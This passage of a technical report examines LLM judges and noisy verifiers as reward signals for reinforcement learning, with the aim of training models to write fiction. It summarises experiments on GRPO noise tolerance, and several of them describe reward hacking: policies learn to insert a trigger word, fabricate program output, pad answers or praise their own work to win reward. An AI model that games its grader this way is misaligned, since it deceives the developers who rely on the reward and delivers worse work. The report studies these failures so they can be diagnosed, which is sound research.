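The case is weaker for claims and research suggestions, where two experts agreed only 56% of the time, so a judge had little consensus to match. High agreement between the judges on these questions shows that they share a standard, but not that the standard is wrong.

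A panel removes only the errors that its members do not share. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge. It cites another in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human scores. A developer would therefore learn little about whether a judge's verdicts are right by running it many times.

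Examples from experts can correct some of the errors that judges share. *LitReview Arena* gave Qwen up to three similar past comparisons for each kind of question, along with research suggestions from expert-written reviews. For overall usefulness, the correlation between Qwen's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The method also improved judges based on GPT, Claude and Llama. Random examples helped less than similar ones. To do the same for fiction, a developer would need expert verdicts on similar stories.

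Model judges do not always do worse than experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The model judge agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other, and it matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to rule out luck, since random guessing would match the majority on at least eight pairs about 5% of the time.

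### Checks to run before training

A developer can look for these errors by comparing the judge's verdicts on pairs of texts with verdicts from the readers the policy is meant to please. At least two readers should judge each pair, and most of the texts should come from the policy, because the judge will score the policy's texts in training.

| Check | What to do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
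| Swap the order | Show every pair both ways | The verdict often changes; for a judge that tosses a coin, it changes half the time |
| Match lengths | Measure accuracy separately where people prefer the longer text and where they prefer the shorter one | Accuracy is much higher when the longer text is better |
| Split by origin | Separate pairs of human texts, pairs of machine texts and mixed pairs | The judge picks machine texts far more often than people do in mixed pairs, or is near 50% on pairs of machine texts |
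| Split by genre | Measure accuracy for each genre the policy will write | Accuracy in any of these genres is near or below 50% |
| Compare developers | Run judges from different developers on the same pairs | The judges agree with each other more than their accuracy can explain |

The length check separates the two invented judges. The judge with random errors is right 75% of the time in both groups, while the one that always picks the longer text is right 100% of the time when the longer text is better and never when the shorter one is. The average of the two groups is the accuracy to expect on a set balanced for length, which is 75% for the first judge and 50% for the second. A real judge might score 85% in the first group and 55% in the second. Its balanced accuracy of 70% looks acceptable, but a policy could exploit the 30-point difference between the groups.

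Measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each genre takes a lot of data. With 100 pairs in a genre, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about ten points either way, and halving that uncertainty takes about 400 pairs. A developer who tests many small genres should expect the judge to score poorly on one or two by chance, and collect more pairs in those genres before rejecting it.

For judges from different developers, the agreement to expect from independent errors is

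expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a and b are the two judges' accuracies. Two judges that are each right 75% of the time should agree on 62.5% of pairs and both be wrong on about 6%. If they agree on 85%, they are both wrong on 17.5%. The developer should read those pairs first, after a further reader has confirmed the human verdicts. If the texts that the judges wrongly chose have something in common, such as heavy description or a neat moral at the end, a policy trained on either judge will probably learn to write that way.

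## How much wrong reward reinforcement learning tolerates

Reinforcement learning tolerates a lot of random error in its rewards. In theory, a grader whose mistakes are random only has to be better than chance. On small programming problems, a model trained with the rewards reversed in a fifth of its groups scored within about a point of one trained on correct rewards. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more harmful, even if they are rare at the start. These experiments all used tasks with answers that a program can check, so they likely overstate how much error is tolerable when training a model to write.

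### Two error rates and Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, every response to a prompt is either good or bad, and the grader gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that a bad response gets a 1. The false negative rate (FNR) is the chance that a good response gets a 0. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that a good response gets a 1, so it equals 1 − FNR. Youden's index combines them:

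J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0, because it rewards good and bad responses equally often. J is negative if the grader rewards bad responses more often than good ones. A grader that rewards 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones has a J of 0.7.

J can be very different from accuracy. If 90% of responses are good, a grader that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its J is 0 and a policy can learn nothing from it.

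### From J to the advantage

The advantages depend on the group's average reward, so the next step is to find that average. Call the share of bad responses b. Good responses earn 1 − FNR on average and bad ones earn FPR, which gives

mean reward = (1 − b)(1 − FNR) + b × FPR = (1 − FNR) − J × b

Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is

σ = √(mean × (1 − mean))

A good response's average reward is J × b above the mean, and a bad response's is J × (1 − b) below it. GRPO divides both by σ:

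average advantage of a good response = J × b / σ

average advantage of a bad response = −J × (1 − b) / σ

gap between them = J / σ

If half the responses are bad, then with a perfect grader, good responses get an average advantage of +1 and bad ones get −1. With the grader whose J is 0.7, the averages are about +0.7 and −0.7. On average, the policy still moves in the right direction, but by less per update.

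### From the advantage to the share of bad responses

A model that can only choose between good and bad has one adjustable number, z, the log-odds of a bad response:

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The policy draws a bad response with probability b, and training on it moves z by (1 − b) times its advantage. It draws a good response with probability 1 − b, and training on it moves z by −b times its advantage. Adding the two gives the average change in z, where η is the learning rate:

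average change in z = −η × b(1 − b) × J / σ

A small change in z changes b by b(1 − b) times as much, so

rate of change of b = −η × (J / σ) × b²(1 − b)²

Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy writes some good and some bad responses, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is above 0, bad responses become rarer until almost none are left. If J is 0, their share stays the same on average. If J is below 0, they become more common until they dominate. Rad and colleagues describe the case above 0 as "rate, not fate", because noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends.

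The paper estimates that a grader with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. This is accurate midway through training but too optimistic near the end, because σ also changes. When half the responses are bad, a grader with both error rates at 25% has the same σ as a perfect grader, and learning runs at half speed. When only 1% are bad, the perfect grader's σ is 0.10 and the noisy grader's is 0.44, so learning is nearly nine times slower. The paper's formulas for late training also show this slowdown. With a perfect grader, ten times as many steps cut the share of bad responses to about a hundredth of its earlier value, but with any false negatives they cut it only to about a tenth.

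### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is good or bad. A grader that overrates long responses, or responses containing a particular word, breaks this assumption. The analysis also assumes that training takes small steps and averages over many samples, and that the policy already writes a good response sometimes, since training cannot reinforce something the policy never produces.

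The "rate, not fate" result also holds only when training omits GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the effect of the reward. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so the policy ends up giving more bad responses however long it trains.

In this model, even with a perfect grader, the kind of good response that was most common at the start crowds out the other good kinds. This matters little for an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but it is a drawback in creative writing, where the policy would always write the same kind of good story.

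### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each program with unit tests, which run the program and check its output, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. For each setting, they trained five models for two passes through the problems and measured how many of 594 new problems the models solved on the first attempt.

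| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. A grader only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The length limit may have caused part of that collapse, because declining models can start writing responses that exceed it, and the software gave those responses a reward of zero even if they were on the right track.

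All the runs stopped after two passes, when the models with a J of 0.3 were still about five or six points behind the one with perfect rewards. The experiment therefore did not test whether noisy training would eventually match clean training, and Rad and colleagues take no position on whether it would.

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, and the paper warns that false positives are especially dangerous. The equation suggests that they do more damage only while most responses are bad. On a prompt where 87% of responses are bad, about the average at the start of training, σ is 0.19 for the grader that makes only false negatives and 0.44 for the one that makes only false positives, so the gap in advantage is more than twice as large for the first grader. A reward from a grader that never accepts a bad response is very informative when good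 responses are rare. Once most responses are good, the equation predicts that false negatives do more damage.

### Reversing the rewards of whole groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise a larger model could tolerate from its verifier, the grader that checks responses for correctness. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 small Python problems with three unit tests each. They sampled 16 programs per problem and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. To add noise, they reversed every test result for every program in a randomly chosen fraction, p, of these groups of 16.

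Suppose four programs pass three, two, one and none of the tests. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and reversing the results turns these into 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. In general, each reward r becomes 1 − r and the group's mean m becomes 1 − m, so a program's distance from the mean becomes

(1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m)

The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage A simply changes sign. Averaged over many groups, the advantage is

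(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

This agrees with the earlier result, because a grader whose error rates both equal p has a J of 1 − 2p. At a flip rate of 20%, the average push is 60% as strong as with correct rewards. At 40% it is 20% as strong, and at 50% it disappears.

The table shows the models' scores on 90 new problems late in training. Each score is the share of unit tests passed, graded without errors and averaged over three to six runs.

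| Groups reversed | 1 − 2p | Score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (very wide) |

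The model stayed within about one point of clean training up to a flip rate of 20% and within about two points at 30%, with the large drop coming at 40%. The intervals allow a real loss of nearly three points at 20%. Plesner and colleagues also caution that runs of this length cannot show whether noisy and clean training would eventually reach the same score.

At 50%, the runs' final scores varied widely and averaged below the 0.487 that the model scored before training. Even when the updates average to zero, each one still moves the model in one direction or another. These runs also kept some useful reward, because the researchers never reversed the penalty for responses with no code, so the policy could still learn to produce a program. The factor 1 − 2p is exact only when there are no such penalties and the updates are small enough that GRPO's cap on their size has no effect.

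An earlier version of the paper suggested that a little noise might help by keeping the model from overfitting to its training problems. According to the current version, the results do not establish this benefit. They also do not establish a general threshold for how accurate a verifier must be.

### Errors on separate responses cost more

Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. Plesner and colleagues also tried reversing a single test for the whole group, all the results for one program, and individual results, each time with a probability of 10%. These are the best scores that two models reached, although three of the GLM4 scores come from a single run:

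| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| Every result in a group | 0.886 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every result for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Individual results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the group cost between 0.5 and 1.5 points, while errors made separately on each program cost between 3.0 and 4.7.

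GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely reason. If all 16 programs in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, even if the verifier reverses its verdict on the whole group. But if it misjudges each program independently with 10% probability, it has an 81% chance of rejecting at least one. If it rejects exactly one, that program gets an advantage of −3.9 and the others get +0.26. Training then strongly penalizes a correct program in a group that should have had no effect. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves.

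A judge of stories also makes most of its mistakes on individual texts or pairs and would rarely reverse the ranking of a whole group. The 3.0 to 4.7 points lost at 10% are therefore a better guide to the likely loss in creative writing than the small losses at 20% in the group experiment.

Tolerance also varies widely between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and in theory learning should only slow down. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving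 away from the reference model, conditions under which noise can lower the final score.

### Training on a model's verdicts

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read a program and one test and predicted whether the program would pass. This is closer to how developers use judges, and the researchers could still check the model's predictions against the real tests throughout training.

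| Source of the reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.704 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.871 |
| Unit tests | 0.900 |

The earlier version of the paper reports that the 30B verifier was about 85% accurate, roughly 15 points above the 4B verifier, so the 4B verifier was about 70% accurate. The current version gives no accuracies but reports that both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct results. If so, most of the 4B verifier's mistakes must have been false positives, where it passed code that failed the test.

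The policy trained with the 4B verifier peaked early and then declined to 0.652. The 4B verifier gave much higher rewards during training than the 30B verifier did, so a developer who watched only the reward would have chosen the worse verifier.

This comparison does not prove that false positives are worse than false negatives, because the 4B verifier was less accurate overall, each verifier was used in only one run, and each graded programs from the policy trained with it. The earlier version of the paper advised developers to put precision first, meaning that a verifier should rarely accept wrong answers even if it rejects more right ones. The current version says the experiment cannot settle the question.

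There is also no single accuracy at which a judge becomes safe to train on. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with an accuracy of at least 92% improved it. The 4B verifier was less than 92% accurate, yet the policy trained with it gained more than 20 points at its peak. The two cases differed in their tasks, models and kinds of error.

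### Errors that a policy can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to a perfect verifier. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final score, as Rad and colleagues predict.

The outcome changed when the verifier also accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still did most of its sums properly, but its accuracy stalled at 64%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a perfect verifier. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write a short program and make up its output, and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

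Measuring J before training would not have predicted the collapse. Few responses trigger such an error at first, so the false positive rate can be very low and J close to 1. As the policy learns to use the word, the false positive rate rises and J falls. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the policy used the word at the start and how much extra reward the word earned. The policy did not exploit a word that worked only half the time.

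Consistent false negatives were less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy switched to Chinese when the verifier rejected correct answers written in English.

A verifier can also become less accurate without being tricked, because it has to grade a better model. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. If a strong model's bad stories are also harder to recognise than a weak model's, testing a judge on stories from early in training will overstate its accuracy on later ones.

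### Can a model learn from random rewards?

The results in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) seem to contradict this. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the policy should not have improved.

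A random reward carries no information about the right answer, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues argue that with random rewards, GRPO's cap on each update strengthens the model's existing habits, and that this model has a useful habit of reasoning in a code-like style. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On new problems that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

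Neither explanation is settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have found this contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. It adds that one of the follow-up studies limited responses to 1,024 tokens, trained on different problems and used a fifth of the original learning rate, so some of the conflict may come from the settings. In its own experiments, models outside the Qwen family improved. It argues that the effect of the cap is too small to teach a model anything, and that random rewards mostly change how varied the model's output is.

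The most direct rebuttal is *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which tests wrong answers rather than random rewards. In it, Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the training data with mistakes the model tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores across five maths tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the answers first labelled as wrong were right. Such mislabelling would make training on wrong answers look less harmful than it is.

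Even so, Egashira and colleagues say the models trained on plausible wrong answers still improved, but by less, whereas training on randomised answers collapsed. Perhaps a policy has to reason fairly well and present its answer properly to match even a wrong answer key.

The dispute matters for training a model to write stories, because the stories may improve for reasons other than the judge's verdicts. Training a second copy of the starting model on random rewards would show how much of the improvement comes from the judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend this check, along with testing more than one family of models.

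### Every task had an answer key

In all of these experiments, a unit test or an answer key separated good responses from bad ones, so the researchers knew exactly how many rewards they had made wrong and could grade the finished models without error.

Nothing comparable exists for the lighthouse openings. Maria and Daniel disagree about them, so if the judge picks the storm opening, that is a false positive by her standard and correct by his. A writing judge's false positive rate can therefore be measured only against a chosen group of readers. A story can also be partly good, while the theory covers only good and bad answers. Rad and colleagues tested their theory only on code, and they list creative writing graded by a language model as a case still to be studied.

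## Turning an agreement rate into a noise rate for writing

Noise rates calculated directly from agreement rates for writing can understate the noise in training, because a policy's rollouts are usually close in quality and judges can agree with people less on such texts. Several of the calculated rates look low enough for training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% agreement on Reddit stories gives a flip rate of 27%, and a model learning to code lost only about two points at 30%. But the 73% comes from pairs of stories with clearly different vote counts. On texts close in quality, agreement can fall to about 55%, a flip rate of 45%.

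### The conversion

Suppose a judge picks the better of two texts with probability a, whichever text comes first. Its flip rate is 1 − a. It prefers the first text with probability a when that text is better and with probability 1 − a when it is worse, so Youden's index is

J = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

J also determines how much of the true difference between rollouts reaches the policy. Suppose the reward is a rollout's win rate against the rest of its group, and a perfect judge would give it a win rate of w. The imperfect judge gives it, on average,

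a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w) = (1 − a) + J × w

The 1 − a term is the same for every rollout, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, leaving the true difference multiplied by J.

The table converts agreement rates from the earlier sections and adds two flip rates from the coding experiment for comparison.

| Judge or experiment | Agreement | Flip rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Arena voters, on chat | 87% | 13% | 0.74 |
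| Reward models trained on Reddit votes, on Reddit stories | 78% | 22% | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Reddit stories | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| *Coding experiment: about 2 points lost* | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Reward model trained on edits, with professional writers | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| *Coding experiment: about 8 points lost* | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Average zero-shot judge, with trained annotators | 54% | 46% | 0.08 |
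| AceMath-7B, on Chinese poetry | 18% | 82% | −0.64 |

On a naive reading, a developer could train on any judge above the 30% row, might try the reward model trained on edits, and should reject the last two. AceMath-7B would teach a policy to write worse poems, although its 18% comes from only about 11 pairs.

The coding rows are themselves lenient, because errors on separate responses cost more than reversing whole groups does.

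### Noisy labels make a judge look worse

People make mistakes too, so a judge's agreement with individual readers understates how often it picks the text that most of them would prefer. The consensus model used earlier for chat votes gives a simple correction. If two people agree with each other at a rate of h, then

J against the consensus = measured J / √(2h − 1)

The reward model trained on edits agreed with individual professional writers 66% of the time, a flip rate of 34%. If those writers agreed with each other 77% of the time, as the MFA-trained writers did when they compared human and machine passages, the square root of 2 × 0.77 − 1 is 0.73, and dividing by it raises J from 0.32 to 0.44. The reward model would then pick the consensus favourite 72% of the time. Its flip rate would be 28%, which passes the 30% test that it failed at 34%.

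The 77% may be too high, because the reward model's test compared versions of the same machine draft, which are probably harder to tell apart. If the writers agreed only 65% of the time, the corrected accuracy would be 79%. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the scores matched the majority of three writers more often than they matched individual writers, as we'd expect if individual verdicts are noisy.

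The correction assumes that the judge and the writers make independent mistakes, and it overstates the judge's accuracy if they share some. It also changes little for a judge near chance. With the same 77%, the average zero-shot judge's J rises only from 0.08 to 0.11. The correction makes a negative J more negative, moving AceMath-7B's from −0.64 to −0.87.

### Rollouts are closer in quality than benchmark pairs

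LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench leave out close pairs because their labels are unreliable, but a policy in training produces many such pairs.

The reward model trained on edits agreed with writers only 55% of the time when its two scores were within half a point of each other. This gives a J of 0.10, a third of its overall value. Some of the drop may come from writers disagreeing with each other. If they agreed only 55% of the time on these pairs, the consensus model would put J back at 0.32. The policy would still learn slowly from these pairs, because a judge would need many verdicts to show such a weak preference.

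The choice of pairs can change a judge's apparent noise rate dramatically, as Landesberg (2026) shows in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Each prompt had four ordinary answers from Llama models and one deliberately bad answer. Landesberg compared GPT-5's preferences with reference scores supplied with the data, leaving out ties:

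| Pairs | Agreement | J |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary answers | 67.6% | 0.35 |
| An ordinary answer and a bad one | 98.2% | 0.96 |
| Both kinds together | 88.2% | 0.76 |

Adding the bad answers cuts the flip rate from 32% to 12% without any change in the judge.

A correlation measured across many prompts can mislead in the same way. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts drew poor answers from every model, and agreement about those prompts raised the overall figure. That agreement would be useless in GRPO, which keeps only the differences between answers to the same prompt.

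Landesberg also ran a pilot on 24 prompts, with four answers per prompt from a single model, similar to a GRPO group. GPT-4.1-mini picked the best of the four 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weak evidence because the pilot had so few prompts and treated GPT-5.2's scores as the truth.

Stronger judges can do much better on close answers. On 500 of the Arena prompts, GPT-5.2's scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 with the reference, the highest of five judges. This may not carry over to writing, since it agreed with trained annotators on only 53% of the writing pairs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*.

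A high score on human stories also doesn't guarantee a good result on a policy's own stories. In the 2025 preprint by Fein and colleagues, the reward model that matched Reddit votes 78% of the time matched crowd readers only 57% of the time on machine-written stories. Its J fell from 0.56 to 0.14, although disagreement among the readers may explain much of that drop.

### Errors that repeat

In the coding experiments, Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, so a program that lost its reward in one pass could earn it in the next. They note that this does not model a verifier with persistent blind spots.

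A 27% flip rate would hardly matter if a writing judge's errors were also independent from one comparison to the next. In a group of 64, the judge compares each rollout with the 63 others. The rollouts' win rates would then still correlate with their true ranks at about 0.92, assuming the judge is equally accurate on every pair.

A judge that misreads a story tends to misread it in every comparison. In Zhou and Li's test of matching answers to a stated style, the best reward model picked the right answer in 67.7% of writing pairs, and picked it out of all four candidates 45.2% of the time. If the model's errors were independent, the right answer would beat all three others only 31% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the model gives each answer a single score, so a right answer with a high enough score beats all three others, while one with a low score can lose to several. In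 training, a mistaken score would likewise make the story's reward wrong.

Swapping the order of two texts gives a rough way to separate errors that repeat from those that don't. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* did this for 263 pairs of creative writing and averaged each judge's accuracy over the two orders. A pair whose verdict changes with the order therefore counts as half right. If the judges called no ties, the share of pairs they got wrong in both orders follows by subtraction:

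| Judge | Agreement | Verdict changed with order | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 51% | 39% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 50% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 12% | 10% |

Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agree with the annotators about equally often but make different kinds of errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choice depends mostly on the order of the texts, so a developer who runs both orders gets no preference on most pairs and a wrong preference on 11%. Kimi-K2.6 is far more consistent when the order changes, but it gives a wrong preference on 39% of pairs, so a developer who chose a judge for its consistency would get more repeated errors.

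Having the same judge score an answer several times helps only a little. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each of four answers, the judge picked the best answer 51.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% when it scored each answer once.

### Genres where the judge prefers the worse text

An average J can combine genres where the judge is useful with genres where it would make the policy worse. The table shows two zero-shot judges on the English pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, with J in brackets:

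| Genre | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All genres | 49.3% (−0.01) | 65.7% (0.31) |
| Promotional writing | 61.7% (0.23) | 66.5% (0.33) |
| Functional documents | 57.4% (0.15) | 70.3% (0.41) |
| Fiction | 40.8% (−0.18) | 65.7% (0.31) |
| Humour | 42.9% (−0.14) | 58.5% (0.17) |
| Scriptwriting | 17.4% (−0.65) | 34.8% (−0.30) |

A policy trained on all these genres with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge would probably get better at advertising and worse at fiction, by the annotators' standard, even though DeepSeek-R1's overall J is almost exactly zero.

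The scriptwriting scores come from very few pairs, but the fiction result is much more reliable. The published percentages imply about 321 pairs of English fiction, and random guessing on that many pairs would rarely score below 44%. ByteDance-Seed-1.6, Qwen-3-235B and Doubao-1.6-flash also scored between 41% and 44%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on Reddit stories, a flip rate of 29%. A developer relying on that result would have accepted the model as a judge of fiction, even though it tends to prefer the worse of two machine-written stories.

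### When every rollout gets the same score

A flip rate counts wrong verdicts, but a judge can also fail by giving no verdict at all. Suppose it gives all four lighthouse openings a 5 out of 5. Every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, however much the openings differ. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

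Now suppose the judge gives the fourth opening a 4:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

Training reinforces the three openings with full marks equally, even if one is excellent and another dull, and strongly discourages the fourth. If the fourth is the opening about the kettle, and the judge marked it down for lacking atmosphere, the policy learns mainly to avoid openings like it.

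Ties are common even with a fine scale. In Landesberg's main experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two ordinary answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg counted each tie as half right, GPT-5's agreement with the reference fell from 67.6% to 55.2%, so its J fell from 0.35 to 0.10.

A missing verdict does less harm than a wrong one, since it wastes samples without pushing the policy in the wrong direction. J does not distinguish between the two. Plesner and colleagues describe two kinds of noise that both have a J of 0.4:

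| Effect on a group's advantages | Reverse 30% of groups | Separate 30% chances of failing every passed test and passing every failed one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 49% |
| Reversed | 30% | 9% |
| All zero | 0% | 42% |

In the right-hand column, a group is reversed only if both errors happen. If only one happens, every program gets the same reward and the advantages are zero. The average push is 40% of the correct one in both columns, but its variance is half as large in the right-hand column.

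Asking a judge to choose between two answers removes most ties. On 7,000 pairs, this cut GPT-5's tie rate from 60% to 4%. Landesberg also measured how much of the possible improvement over random choice the judge achieved, and this share rose from 21% to 61%. But with four answers to choose from, comparing every pair lowered GPT-4.1-mini's share from 26% to 12% on 100 prompts. And if two texts are equally good, a forced choice replaces a harmless tie with a random winner, which GRPO then rewards.

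### How well accuracy predicts training results

Even when measured correctly, a reward model's accuracy may be a poor predictor of how well it trains a policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this spread as the reward variance over the responses the policy is likely to write. They prove a lower bound on training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. Training can therefore be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model,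 if the model gives all likely responses nearly the same score.

To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general instructions. They used an existing reward model in place of human preferences, so they could measure the true reward throughout. They then trained new reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the range of the true scores without changing their order.

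| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The best predictor was a combination of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

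The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful. The comparison includes only a few reward models, and the researchers built the squeezed one to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more in longer training. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall as the policy exploited their errors.

Low variance is probably less of a problem in GRPO than in RLOO, the related method that the experiment used. RLOO compares each response's score with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which would restore the squeezed scores to their full spread unless rounding had already turned them into ties. The division would also magnify any noise in the scores.

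For writing, the difference between the two accuracy columns may be the more important result. The reward model trained only on the dataset's responses was right 76% of the time on similar responses but 59% of the time on the policy's. Its J falls from 0.52, which passes the naive test, to 0.17, which fails it. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

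Accuracy is a better guide when a developer uses the judge only to pick the best of several finished texts, which is called best-of-N selection. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, even if its scores are close together. The professional writers preferred the revisions that scored highest, which shows that the reward model can pick a good revision. But a policy trained on it would have many more chances to exploit its mistakes.

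The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the reward model that raised the true reward most differed between language models. The reward model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance in its scores for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own scores, but not the largest increase in the true reward.

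## What happened when models were trained to write for a judge

Training on a judge's verdicts can improve a model's writing, and human raters preferred the results in several experiments. But policies trained only on a scalar reward model learned to pad their answers, praise their own work or return to the same theme whatever the prompt. In the most detailed of these experiments, from October 2026, an outside writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100 while the reward kept rising. A run with penalties added during training finished at 60.5. None of the studies reports having professional writers compare a policy's work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

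### What human raters preferred

The easiest task was writing short Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or a friend's new car. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on this task with two rewards. One reward came from a language model with an optimised prompt, which classified each greeting as good or bad. The other came from a scalar reward model trained on labels from a panel of model agents that generated arguments for and against each greeting.

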